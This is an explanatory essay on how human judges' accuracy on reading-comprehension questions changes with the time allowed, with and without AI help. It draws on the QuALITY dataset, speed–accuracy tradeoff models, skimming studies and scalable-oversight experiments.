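# How a human judge's accuracy changes with the time allowed, with and without AI help

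## Measuring a judge's accuracy against the clock

People generally judge whether an answer is correct more accurately when they have more time, at least up to a point. Psychologists have studied this trade-off between speed and accuracy for decades. It now also matters in AI research, because people who check an AI system's work seldom have time to redo it. The system can offer them help, such as a chat, an argument for one answer, a quotation from the source or an explanation. This help might make up for the lack of time, or it might waste the time they have. To tell which, we first need to know how accuracy changes with time.

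Suppose a reader has a story of just under 4,000 words and must choose among four answers to a question about how one character, Meredith, feels about the rest of the crew. The question calls for interpretation, so searching for her name will find her scenes but not necessarily the answer. In 45 seconds, the reader can do that search, glance at two or three scenes and pick the option that seems to fit. At an ordinary pace of about 250 words a minute, the reader would see less than a twentieth of the story in that time. With an hour, the reader can finish the whole story in about a quarter of the time, then return to the relevant scenes and check each option against them.

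This reader is a judge, a person who must decide which answer is correct, or whether a given answer is correct. The 45 seconds and the hour are time budgets, the most time an experimenter allows for one judgment. A judge may use less than the full budget. If an experimenter gives many judges many questions at several budgets and plots the share of correct judgments against the budget, the result is an accuracy–time curve. The curve's ceiling is the level it approaches as time grows without limit. The ceiling may be below 100% because some questions are ambiguous and some judges misread. Judges are unaided when they have no AI help and assisted when they do.

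### Three possible shapes

Few people doubt that a judge's accuracy rises steeply at first as the time allowed increases. The dispute is over what happens later, particularly when an AI is helping. Accuracy may keep rising, with each extra minute adding less than the one before (diminishing returns). It may level off at some time budget (a plateau). Or it may peak and then fall (a reversal).

It is hard to tell whether accuracy has stopped rising with more time or is still rising slowly. Detecting a rise from 89% to 91%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes roughly 3,500 independent judgments at each of the two time limits. An experiment that finds no difference between ten minutes and twenty may have been too small to detect one.

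All three shapes occur in measured data, though the clearest examples come from machines. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini multiple-choice questions about long texts and let the models see increasing amounts of each text. They measured the allowance in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The question sets included QuALITY, whose texts average about 5,000 tokens, and ∞Bench, whose texts average 184,000.

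| Shape | Model and questions | Accuracy as the text allowance grows |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | GPT-4o on QuALITY, passages in original order | 74.1% (500 tokens), 81.7% (1,000), 86.4% (2,000), 88.9% (4,000), 90.4% (8,000) |
| Plateau | GPT-4o-mini on ∞Bench, most relevant passages first | 69.9% (1,500), 76.0% (10,000), 77.0% (20,000), 77.8% (30,000), 77.2% (40,000) |
| Reversal | GPT-4o-mini on ∞Bench, passages in original order | 68.9% (1,500), 84.1% (10,000), 83.6% (20,000), 82.5% (30,000), 81.6% (40,000) |

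These figures are only an analogy for human judges, since a person given extra minutes need not spend them reading more text. Two features of the table still carry over. On ∞Bench, the same model's curve levelled off or turned down depending only on the order of the passages, so the shape of the curve depends on the set-up as much as on the reader. And from 10,000 tokens on, the falling curve lies above the flat one. A judge whose accuracy falls with more time would have done better to stop sooner, but may still be more accurate than a judge whose accuracy never falls.

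### The QuALITY questions

Besides appearing in the table, *QuALITY* is the source of the questions in many of the experiments on AI-assisted judging. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created the dataset because they wanted questions that a reader could not answer by skimming. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on 381 English texts. Three quarters of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The question about Meredith comes from this dataset.

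Twenty-two freelance writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, wrote the questions. Two writers worked on each text, and each read it in full and wrote ten questions. A writer earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions: most people who read the text without a time limit chose the writer's answer, most of them also rated the question answerable and unambiguous, and most people who had only 45 seconds got it wrong. Writers received feedback after each round, so they could learn what made hurried readers fail. On average, 4.2 of the ten questions earned the bonus.

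Pang and colleagues ran two checks to find out which questions qualified, with 45 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All the workers had passed a reading test.

In the speed check, five workers answered each question. Each worker first read the question and its four options, without the text and with no time limit, then pressed a button to see the text for 40 seconds. During that time the worker could skim or search for keywords. Once the text disappeared, the worker had 5 more seconds to choose an answer, and a blank counted as wrong. Workers earned a bonus for every correct answer. One question in ten was a planted one that a quick search could answer, and workers got 83.8% of these right, which is good evidence that they were trying.

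In the untimed check, a worker received one text with all twenty of its questions, read the text, then answered the questions and rated the quality of each one. Three workers did this for each training question and five for each question reserved for testing. Workers estimated that the job took 50 to 60 minutes. Pang and colleagues then dropped every question that lacked a majority answer or that most workers called ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of the original 7,620.

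The HARD subset contains the 3,360 questions (49.9% of the total) that most of the timed workers missed. The rest are called EASY.

To measure human accuracy, the team had three new workers answer each of 367 randomly chosen questions without a time limit. Their majority vote was correct on 93.5% of the questions (89.1% on HARD and 97.0% on EASY).

### Why this is only a two-point curve

Single workers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time in QuALITY's speed check, and agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time in its untimed check. QuALITY gives only these two points on an accuracy–time curve, and all three shapes fit them. Accuracy might reach 91% after ten minutes and stay there, rise slowly until the end, or peak at 95% after half an hour and then fall as the reader tires.

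The right-hand point's position on the time axis is also uncertain. The untimed check had no time limit, so the point can only be placed by the time workers took. They spent their hour on twenty questions after reading the text once, which doesn't show how long each question took. The two checks differ in more than time, because timed workers saw the question before the text and untimed workers read the text before answering.

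Timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, although the time limit stayed at 45 seconds throughout. Pang and colleagues think the workers probably developed better ways of searching. A 19-point gain from practice is as large as many of the effects that experimenters hope to get from extra time, so if the same judges move from short time limits to long ones, experimenters can easily mistake the effect of practice for the effect of time.

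### Selection by failure at 45 seconds

Accuracy on HARD questions appears to depend strongly on time, partly because of how the questions were selected. A question is HARD only if at most two of its five timed workers answered it correctly, so timed accuracy on HARD cannot exceed 40% when measured with those same workers' answers.

If all the questions were equally difficult at 45 seconds, and each worker had a 48.2% chance of answering any one correctly, luck alone would put about 53% of the questions into HARD. The recorded votes on those questions would average 31% correct, but five new workers with the same 45 seconds would average 48.2% on them. Accuracy would appear to rise by 17 points with no extra time, an effect known as regression to the mean.

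Luck is only part of the explanation, because HARD questions really are harder. The untimed majority did worse on them than on EASY ones, and so did computer programs, which had no time limit. The best system that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 55.4% on all the test questions and 46.1% on the HARD ones. But the steep rise in accuracy on HARD questions from 45 seconds to an hour mixes a real effect with a selection effect, and only testing new judges at 45 seconds could separate the two.

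The full set has a milder version of the same problem. Writers were paid for questions that hurried readers failed, which lowered accuracy at short time limits, and the team threw out questions on which unhurried readers disagreed, which raised accuracy when readers had plenty of time. These choices made sense for building a demanding reading test, but they mean that QuALITY probably overstates how much time helps on an ordinary question.

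### Correcting for guesses

A judge who knows nothing still gets some answers right. Let p be the judge's accuracy and c the chance of a correct blind guess, which is 0.25 with four options and 0.5 with two. Suppose the judge knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

k = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A judge who is 60% correct with four options therefore has a corrected score of 0.35 / 0.75, or 0.47. With two options, the same 60% gives 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.20, and a judge would need to be about 73% correct to match the four-option score. This difference matters when comparing studies, because many debate experiments (in which two debaters argue for competing answers and the judge picks one) offer two options, while QuALITY offers four.

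The official leaderboard on NYU MLL's *QuALITY* page applies the same correction through its "SAT-style score", which subtracts a third of a point for every wrong answer. With four options, this works out to the same formula. The human majority scores 91.4 overall and 85.4 on HARD. For single workers, the correction turns 48.2% and 91.2% into 0.31 and 0.88. The correction only shifts and stretches the vertical axis, so it cannot change the shape of a curve.

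The formula assumes blind guesses, but guesses on QuALITY need not be blind. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models QuALITY questions without the texts. At least two of the three picked the right option on 49.7% of the questions, compared with the 15.6% expected from pure guessing. The models may have memorized some answers, since the stories and questions have been public for years. Presumably some wrong options also look wrong without the text, which a person could notice too. If so, the true c for a human judge is above 0.25 and the corrected scores are too high. The blanks in the speed check have the opposite effect, because a worker who ran out of time lost even the one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

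### Single judges and majority votes

The 93.5% is the accuracy of a majority vote of three people, and the 48.2% is the accuracy of people working alone. Putting both on one curve attributes the effect of voting to time. If three judges are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78% of the time with no extra time. Voting can also lower accuracy. If three such judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

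On QuALITY, the gain from more time is about the same for single workers and majorities. Single workers went from 48.2% to 91.2%, and majorities went from about 50% (the share of questions not labelled HARD) to 93.5%. The 91.2% is slightly inflated because those workers' votes helped determine which answers counted as correct. If workers with that accuracy made independent errors, a majority of three would be right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right only 93.5% of the time, which suggests that careful readers tend to get the same questions wrong, and more time may do little to help with those.

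### How AI systems score now

In 2021, models scored far below people on QuALITY. By 2025, Laitenberger and colleagues had measured 91.2% for GPT-4o with the full text, on the 2,086 questions of the development set. In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues reported 95.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. That score is not directly comparable with the human 93.5%, because the 2026 test used 1,500 questions left after the team removed those that models could answer without the text, and the human figure comes from 367 questions with no such filter.

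Still, an AI that helps a judge with these questions will now usually know the answer, and so will a human with plenty of time to read. Experimenters who want the judge to need help have to make the judge's task harder, and debate experiments have done this by hiding the text and by limiting the time.

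## The view that accuracy rises with time and then levels off

Psychologists call the relationship between time and accuracy the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Most of them think accuracy stays at chance until people have taken in enough to do better than guess, then rises steeply, then more slowly, until it levels off. Good evidence supports this view, and much of it consists of whole curves measured at many time limits. But almost all of this evidence comes from decisions that take less than five seconds, while a judge reading a story has minutes.

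### Measuring a whole curve

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews more than a century of this research and dates the first evidence about choices to 1911. That year, Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and found that accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time people took. Later experimenters controlled how long people had to answer, because people who set their own pace tend to be slow on the questions they find hard.

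Experimenters can control how long people take by setting a deadline, as Heitz and Engle did in 2007. Participants saw a string of five letters, such as HHHHH or HHSHH, and pressed a key to report the middle one, which is harder when the letters around it are different. There were six deadlines, from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Heitz and Engle compared people with high and low scores on a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. On the mismatched strings, both groups were at about chance when they answered fastest and seemed to reach the same accuracy when they had the most time, but the high scorers improved faster in between. An experiment with only one deadline could have found a large difference between the groups or none, depending on the deadline.

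One weakness of deadlines is that people know them in advance and can plan to guess. In a response-signal experiment, participants must instead wait for a cue that comes at an unpredictable moment, then answer at once. Heitz traces the method to a 1973 test of the "fast guess" theory, which holds that people either guess immediately or work the answer out in full, and that accuracy rises with time only because the mix of the two changes. Accuracy still rose with time when the cue made fast guessing impossible, so Heitz considers the theory untenable. He also describes a comparison of deadlines and response signals in the same people on the same task. The two curves agreed surprisingly well, although accuracy was somewhat lower with signals.

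Researchers who study language often ask for many answers to a single item. In an experiment from *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, participants read a sentence one word at a time, then saw an invented noun and judged whether it had been in the sentence. They answered at each of 18 tones, 250 milliseconds apart, so each trial recorded their judgments over about four and a half seconds. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access* explains that a single average response time can hide the difference between how quickly people finish a mental process and how likely they are to finish it correctly.

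That difference is clear in work on sentence comprehension, much of which follows methods developed by the psychologist Brian McElree. *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism* reports curves for sentences with different numbers of words between the subject and its verb. The more words there were, the lower the ceiling. Readers recovered the subject fastest when no words came between, but otherwise the number of words did not affect their speed. Heitz and Engle, by contrast, had found a difference in speed but not in ceiling.

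AI help could let judges reach their maximum accuracy sooner, in which case it will matter at short time budgets and make no difference at long ones. It could also raise that maximum, and then it will matter however long the judge has. An experiment with one time budget can't distinguish between these two effects.

### The standard formula

Psychologists usually plot d′ (read "d-prime") instead of the percentage correct. Suppose each option gives the judge an impression of how right it is, and this impression varies randomly. Then d′ is the average gap between the impressions that a right and a wrong option make, divided by the standard deviation of the random variation. At d′ = 0 the judge cannot tell them apart. The usual curve is

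d′(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − t₀))) for times t after t₀, and zero before that.

The judge does no better than chance until time t₀. Accuracy then rises toward a ceiling, L, and the rate, b, determines how quickly it approaches L.

A judge who picks whichever of two options makes the stronger impression is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The √2 appears because the judge compares two noisy impressions, and the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of either one.

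The invented values L = 2, b = 0.02 per second and t₀ = 20 seconds illustrate the formula for a judge working on a scale of minutes.

- At 45 seconds, d′ = 2(1 − exp(−0.5)) = 0.79, and the judge is right about 71% of the time.
- At 90 seconds, d′ = 2(1 − exp(−1.4)) = 1.51, which gives about 86%.
- At 300 seconds, d′ = 2(1 − exp(−5.6)) = 1.99, which gives about 92%.

The gap between d′ and its ceiling halves every 35 seconds. Accuracy rises by 15 percentage points in the 45 seconds after the first measurement, and by about 6 in the next three and a half minutes. Going from five minutes to an hour adds less than a tenth of a point. With four options, the same d′ would give lower percentages, because any of three wrong options could look better than the right one.

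The formula has three unknowns, and Heitz notes that an experiment needs at least three deadlines to describe the curve mathematically, though five to eight are not unusual. *QuALITY* has two points, at 45 seconds and with no limit, which are too few to fit it.

*The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic* (Pew, 1969) gives a rival formula. Across a wide variety of tasks, Pew found that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rises in a straight line with response time. Under this formula accuracy also levels off, but only as it approaches 100%, so anyone given enough time would get everything right. The two formulas are hard to tell apart at short times, and psychologists often use the log-odds scale to straighten data that they have also fitted with the standard curve, as Heitz and Engle did.

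### Why more time helps

The leading explanation is that people accumulate evidence until they have enough. The mathematics behind it dates from the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and Alan Turing separately worked out how to test a hypothesis by taking samples one at a time and stopping as soon as the evidence was strong enough. In 1958, the psychologist Becker tested whether people do something similar. His participants turned over as many cards as they liked, each marked P or Q, and then said which of several decks the cards came from, such as one with twice as many Ps as Qs or one with equal numbers. According to Heitz, they behaved roughly as Wald's mathematics predicts.

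The drift-diffusion model is a continuous version of the card game. In the notation of *Semantic influences on object detection*, a running total of evidence y changes over each small interval of time dt by

dy = v dt + dn,

where v is the drift rate, the average strength of the evidence, and dn is random noise with variance s² dt. A positive total favours the right answer, and a negative one favours the wrong answer. The judge stops when the total reaches a boundary at +a or −a and gives the corresponding answer. *Duration discrimination* describes two further parts of the model: a starting point, which lies nearer one boundary if the judge already leans towards an answer, and a non-decision time, which plays much the same role as t₀.

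If the total starts at zero, the judge's accuracy is

1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²)).

The odds of being right are exp(2av/s²), so doubling the distance to the boundary, a, squares them. A judge who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. If that judge demands twice as much evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94% accuracy. The average decision time is (a/v) tanh(av/s²), which nearly triples in this example.

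For a judge who is already quite accurate, the average time is close to a/v, so the logarithm of the odds is close to 2v²/s² times the average time, which is Pew's straight line. The simple model therefore has no ceiling below 100%. If the evidence leans even slightly towards the truth, a judge who takes long enough can get as close to 100% as they like.

People often stop well before that, sometimes for good reason. Heitz describes experiments in which participants come close to the boundary that earns the most reward per unit of time, and slow down when the gap between questions is longer. Someone paid by the question has a similar incentive to move on. Heitz also warns that deadlines well beyond the time people would normally take have little or no effect. If judges are allowed twenty minutes but most answer after six, we learn little about the effect of twenty minutes of thought.

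### Why accuracy levels off below 100%

For the model to produce a ceiling on accuracy, the quality of the evidence must vary from question to question. This is a standard assumption. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* explains that modellers typically hold the drift rate constant within a decision but let it vary between decisions.

If a judge must answer a single question with drift rate v at time t, and no boundary stops them earlier, the total at time t has an average of vt and a variance of s²t. The judge is right if the total is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(vt / (s√t)), or Φ(v√t / s). The average grows in proportion to time, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of time, so accuracy approaches 100% as t increases.

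Now suppose the drift rate differs across questions, with average v and standard deviation h. Variation in drift adds up over time much faster than noise, because a question with weak evidence has weak evidence in every second. Its contribution to the variance of the total is h²t². Over the whole set of questions, the total then has average vt and variance s²t + h²t², and accuracy is

Φ(vt / √(s²t + h²t²)) = Φ(v√t / √(s² + h²t)).

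As t grows, s² becomes negligible next to h²t, and accuracy levels off at Φ(v/h).

This ceiling is the share of questions on which the evidence, as the judge takes it in, leans towards the right answer. If v/h = 1.41, that share is 92%. On the other 8%, the evidence leans the wrong way, and more time only makes the judge more likely to get them wrong. The overall curve levels off even though accuracy is still rising on most questions and falling on a few.

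The formulas predict different times at which accuracy stops rising. In the table below, all three give the same accuracy at 45 seconds. The diffusion and standard curves also both start at 20 seconds and have the same ceiling, and Pew's line matches the standard curve at 90 seconds.

| Time allowed | Standard curve | Diffusion model, fixed deadline | Pew's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 71% | 71% | 71% |
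| 90 seconds | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 10 minutes | 92% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 92% | nearly 100% |

The standard curve and Pew's line stay within about a point and a half of each other between 45 and 90 seconds, but differ by almost eight points at five minutes. An experimenter who measured only short time budgets and extended the curve by formula could therefore predict very different accuracies for long ones, depending on the formula. The diffusion curve still rises about two points between five and ten minutes, which an experiment can easily miss.

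### From seconds to minutes: skimming

Psychologists have mostly fitted these models to quick decisions. The examples in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* include judging brightness, detecting movement and deciding whether a string of letters is a word. There are hints, some from insects, that the general idea holds over longer periods. An ant colony chooses a new nest once enough scouts have gathered at a site, and Heitz reports that colonies in harsh conditions need fewer scouts before choosing, so they choose faster but less well. But a judge reading a story is doing something much closer to ordinary reading, for which the relevant research is on skimming.

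*Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) summarises earlier experiments. In 1982, Masson had people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds and then judge whether statements matched the text. The faster they read, the lower their d′, and it fell by about the same amount for important points, minor details and inferences. Carver found much the same with 100-word passages shown for different lengths of time. Dyson and Haselgrove found that people gave worse answers when they read 500 words at about twice their usual speed. These results support the view that accuracy rises with time, at least up to a few minutes. They are less informative about whether it then levels off, because the experiments mostly compared normal reading with faster reading.

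Duggan and Payne tested whether people who have time to read only half of a text do better to skim all of it or read half of it properly. They gave 32 students two articles adapted from *Scientific American*, each a little over 3,000 words. The students had 313 seconds for one article and 325 for the other, so they would have had to read 600 words a minute to finish. Each student skimmed one article and read the first or second half of the other at a normal pace. Then, without the text, they judged 54 statements as true or false.

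Skimming helped with the main points. Skimmers accepted 83% of the true statements about important ideas and 28% of the false ones, while students who had read half the text accepted 67% and 29%. d′ was 1.67 for the skimmers and 1.13 for the other group. The two groups did not differ reliably on minor details or inferences.

But skimmers were also more inclined to answer "true" to everything. On minor details, they accepted 70% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones, compared with 61% and 32% for the half-readers. The two groups' d′ on these statements was nearly the same (0.92 and 0.86), so they differed mostly in their willingness to say yes, which is worrying in a judge whose job is to catch wrong answers.

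In one follow-up experiment, students who saw only the first half of every paragraph, or only the second half, did about as well as the skimmers. Duggan and Payne concluded that the advantage of skimming may come mainly from spreading time across the whole text, and less from finding the important parts. However, *Skim reading by satisficing*, their later analysis of the eye movements from that experiment, found that readers could direct their attention to the most important information and that doing so improved their scores.

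Layout also mattered. When the article was split into web pages that readers could reach only through a menu hierarchy, skimming no longer beat reading half (d′ of 1.19 and 1.22 on the important points). With more links between the pages, skimming was again better (1.44 and 1.05). Judges with the same text and the same time can do better or worse depending on how easily they can move around the text.

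Duggan and Payne think skimmers keep reading a paragraph until it stops yielding enough new information, then jump to the next one. The eye-tracking data fit this rule, since skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, and more on early pages than on late ones. Writers tend to put important things first, and later passages partly repeat earlier ones, so each extra minute with a text adds less than the one before. The rule resembles the boundary in the diffusion model, because in both cases the person decides when they have enough information to stop. But returns diminish for skimmers because later seconds bring less new information, whereas in the diffusion model every second brings evidence of the same average strength and returns diminish because of how noise averages out.

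All of these experiments gave skimmers and half-readers the same time limit, so they compare two strategies at a single time limit and don't show how a judge's accuracy changes with time. The students also read the text before seeing the statements, whereas a judge usually knows the question first and can go back to check. A short story doesn't put its main point at the top of each paragraph, and skimming may not help much with a question that calls for inference, like the one about Meredith's feelings.

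### The limit on reading speed

Speed-reading courses promise something like training that makes the whole curve steeper, so that a judge reaches in one minute the accuracy that now takes ten. In 2016, Rayner, Schotter and colleagues reviewed the science of reading in *So much to read, so little time* to assess this promise. When the review came out, Schotter urged people to be sceptical of any method that claims to double or triple reading speed without loss of understanding, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*.

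Reading speed is limited partly by eye movements. Readers take in only a little text each time their eyes pause, and moving to the next spot takes time too. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* reports that college-educated adults who read well manage about 200 to 400 words a minute. It also describes a speed-reading champion said to have read a Harry Potter novel at more than 4,200 words a minute. A 4,000-word story would take less than a minute at that speed, compared with 10 to 20 minutes at 200 to 400 words a minute.

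This sets a minimum time for some judgments. If answering a question requires reading the whole story, no judge can reach their ceiling in five minutes, and the worked example's rate of 0.02 per second is far too high. Cutting the rate to 0.002 and keeping everything else the same gives an accuracy of about 53% at 45 seconds, 73% at five minutes and 90% at twenty minutes. The curve has the same shape and ceiling, but at five minutes accuracy is now only partway to that ceiling. If the answer is in a single paragraph that a keyword search will find, the original rate might be about right.

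### What carries over to long texts

Three parts of this view also apply to judging answers about a text. Accuracy rises with time, since people understand and remember less of a text when they have less time for it, at every length the experimenters tried. The rise begins only after a delay, because nobody can judge an answer before reading the question and finding some relevant part of the text. Judges also choose when to stop, and they stop sooner when time is short.

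The ceiling is less well supported. Accuracy surely stops rising eventually, but the formula Φ(v/h) assumes that the judge collects evidence at a steady rate, forgets none of it, never tires and never changes method. Those assumptions are reasonable for someone looking at a string of letters for half a second. Someone twenty minutes into a story may have forgotten the beginning, or may have settled on an answer and be reading the rest to confirm it. If fatigue or forgetting outweighed the new evidence, accuracy would fall, which neither formula allows for.

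The exact shape is an assumption too. In a long text, a judge may find nothing useful for three minutes and then come across the sentence that settles the matter. Suppose that judges either find the decisive passage or guess between two options, and that each judge still searching has the same chance of finding it in any given second. The share who have found it then follows the same exponential curve as d′ in the standard formula. With a start of 20 seconds, a rate of 0.02 per second and a ceiling of 92%, average accuracy is 67% at 45 seconds, 82% at 90 seconds and 92% at 300 seconds, compared with 71%, 86% and 92% in the worked example. The average rises smoothly even though each judge jumps from guessing to knowing. This is close to the fast-guess theory, which experiments with response signals ruled out for simple decisions but which could be right when someone has to search a story.

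If judges mostly lack one passage, help that takes them straight to it could save nearly all of their search time. If they need to understand the whole story, a pointer to one passage will save much less. Help also takes time to use. Allen et al. cite a study of clinical decisions in which the accuracy gain from a web-based medical search system shrank from 32% to 6% as time pressure increased.

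## The view that AI help makes up for missing time

AI help can also be very useful to a judge who is short of time. A judge who has five minutes for a long story mostly lacks reading time, and a language model can read the whole story in seconds. If the assistant finds the passage that answers a question and the judge only has to check it, the judge should get most of the accuracy of an unhurried reader in a fraction of the time.

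### Five minutes with a chat assistant

The main evidence for this view comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. To study this with the models of the time, the team looked for tasks on which a model did better than ordinary people but worse than experts. QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, met this condition once they limited people to five minutes per question, since the stories usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

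The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters. The interface pasted the story into the chat as the first message and showed the question and its four options in a separate pane, so the assistant had the question only if the judge typed it in. The judge picked an answer and a confidence level, and when the timer ran out the interface submitted whatever the judge had selected. Judges were instructed not to read the story from start to finish and warned that the assistant would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right by itself.

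Four judges, hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI, answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unaided judge, 5 minutes (average of four) | 48.6% |
| Weighted vote of four unaided judges | 50.0% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 66.9% |
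| One assisted judge, 5 minutes (average of four) | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four assisted judges | 86.0% |
| Majority of three readers with no time limit (Pang and colleagues) | 93.5% |

For the fourth row, the model wrote 20 separate lines of reasoning for each question, and a second model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, chose one. The weighted vote turns each judge's confidence into probabilities for the four options, multiplies the four judges' probabilities for each option, and picks the option with the highest result. A judge who is only guessing therefore has no influence.

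Single judges with AI help scored 28 points higher than single judges without it and 10 points higher than the best model-only method, so they were doing more than copying the assistant's answers. The fairest comparison with unlimited time is the 91.2% that single workers reached in QuALITY's untimed check. Measured against that figure, AI help closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between a five-minute limit and no limit.

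Voting added nine points for assisted judges and only about one for unaided judges. Each assisted judge held a separate conversation with the model, so they may have run into different mistakes, which a vote can cancel out.

Judges' average confidence also rose with help, from 38% to 75%, which is close to how often they were right. But the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 89 of the 100 questions and was wrong on about 11 of those.

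### How the judges spent the five minutes

The judges used the assistant mainly to find evidence. One said the most reliable method was to ask a question and then ask for the quotation containing the answer. The judge could search the story for the quoted words, which takes seconds and shows whether the assistant made them up. Even a paraphrase often contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that the judge could search for to find the right scene. Later experimenters gave judges such quotations directly, as snippets.

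One of the conversations that Bowman and colleagues published shows how a judge can work around a poor answer. The question was what a night in the Jovian Chamber had cost a space patrolman called Dennis, besides money. When the judge asked for the excerpt that gave the answer, the assistant said that the visit had let a pirate escape, but the passage it quoted doesn't mention a pirate. The judge then asked whether Dennis was ever mugged and whether he had a girlfriend, because one option said that a Martian had mugged him and another that he had lost his girlfriend. The assistant said yes to the mugging, then described a space battle. It was much more specific about the girlfriend, saying that she had broken off their engagement. The judge used the available time to test the details on which the options differed, which is much less work than understanding the story.

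The assistant's help worked better for facts than for interpretation. Judges found that the more open a question was, the more the assistant invented things or relied on weak hints in the text. The question about Meredith's feelings towards the crew is one of these harder, open questions.

The time limit also seems to have prevented some checking. Bowman and colleagues ran the same experiment on MMLU, a set of exam questions for students and professionals, with no time limit. Judges liked to ask about each option separately as a true-or-false question and restart the conversation in between, because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. They averaged 10.9 turns and two restarts per question, compared with 6.3 turns and almost no restarts on QuALITY. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that many successful participants in another oversight experiment, who spent a median of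 seven minutes per question, caught the model contradicting itself by asking targeted questions. It warns that this may stop working as models become more consistent.

### How much the result can bear

Bowman and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with AI help, but they tested only one time budget. Their result cannot show whether help raises the highest accuracy judges can reach or only lets them reach it sooner. With half an hour per question, judges might even do better by reading the story themselves.

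Without knowing how unaided accuracy rises between five and thirty minutes, we cannot convert the 28-point gain from AI help into minutes saved. Suppose unaided accuracy rose linearly from 48.6% at five minutes to 91.2% at thirty. An unaided judge would then need about 22 minutes to reach the 76.8% that an aided judge reaches in five, so help would save 17 minutes per question. If the gap to 91.2% instead halved every five minutes, the unaided judge would need about 13 minutes, and help would save eight.

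The team hired a fifth judge for these questions but excluded that person from the results for scoring 89% unaided. Bowman and colleagues thought the judge was unusually talented at speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. Reading a 4,000-word story in five minutes takes 800 words a minute, twice the top of the ordinary range, so the judge was probably also very good at finding the right passage. The exclusion suited the team's purpose, which required judges who lacked something the model could supply, but it makes the results less useful for estimating how much AI help improves accuracy for people in general. With the fifth judge included, average unaided accuracy would have been about 57%, and if that judge had also scored 89% with help, the average gain would have been 23 points.

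The judges answered different questions with and without help, but this matters less. One set of 100 may have been easier by chance, but the standard error of such differences is at most about 6.5 points, and the gain is more than four times that. The lead over the best model-only method is less certain, because it is smaller and compares results on the judges' 100 questions with results on the full validation set.

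Judges also saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn what worked. Someone supervising an AI on a question nobody has answered gets no such feedback. The unaided condition came second, so any lasting benefit should have favoured it. Accuracy with help rose only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work, averaged over both sets of questions. However, 100 questions at five minutes each can take more than eight hours. The judges may have been tired or bored by the time they worked without the assistant, and nobody paid them extra for correct answers. A fairer design would have given half of them the unaided questions first.

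The 28 points are too large for any of these problems to fully explain, but they come from four people, one model and one time limit.

### Saving time and raising accuracy

AI help can let a judge reach the same accuracy sooner, or higher accuracy in the same time. A single improvement can appear in either form, depending on whether the experimenter fixes the time or the judge decides when to stop.

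In the worked example from the previous section, suppose help doubles the rate from 0.02 to 0.04 per second and changes nothing else. At a fixed 45 seconds, accuracy rises from 71% to 81%. An assisted judge who is content with 71% can stop after about 33 seconds. At five minutes, help no longer improves accuracy because both curves have reached the ceiling, but an assisted judge still reaches any given accuracy sooner.

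Among the experiments that measured both time and accuracy, *Scim* (Fok, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2023) is a fairly clear example of AI help saving time. The tool, also called Scim, highlights sentences in scientific papers that a language model has picked out as important. Nineteen people, most of them graduate students, answered multiple-choice questions about papers with Scim and with an ordinary document reader. They kept trying until they chose the right option, which took 94 seconds on average with Scim and 118 without. Their first answers were about equally accurate (80% with Scim and 76% without).

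The time saving was largest when the answer was in a highlighted sentence (94 seconds against 127). When it was elsewhere, the difference was 13 seconds and could easily have been due to chance. So the tool mostly helped when it highlighted the answer, but it didn't slow readers down when it failed to.

*U-Lens* covers a task closer to checking an AI's work. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to check long AI-written answers on history, science and people's lives before handing them to an imaginary teammate. Participants could check only five statements per answer, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model. The U-Lens tool marked and ranked doubtful passages, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check. The comparison tool labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, so participants had some AI help in both conditions.

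A check took 2.65 minutes on average with U-Lens and 3.52 with the simpler labels, and the whole task took 22 minutes instead of 29. Participants also used fewer of their five checks on statements that contained no error (0.13 on average, compared with 1.75).

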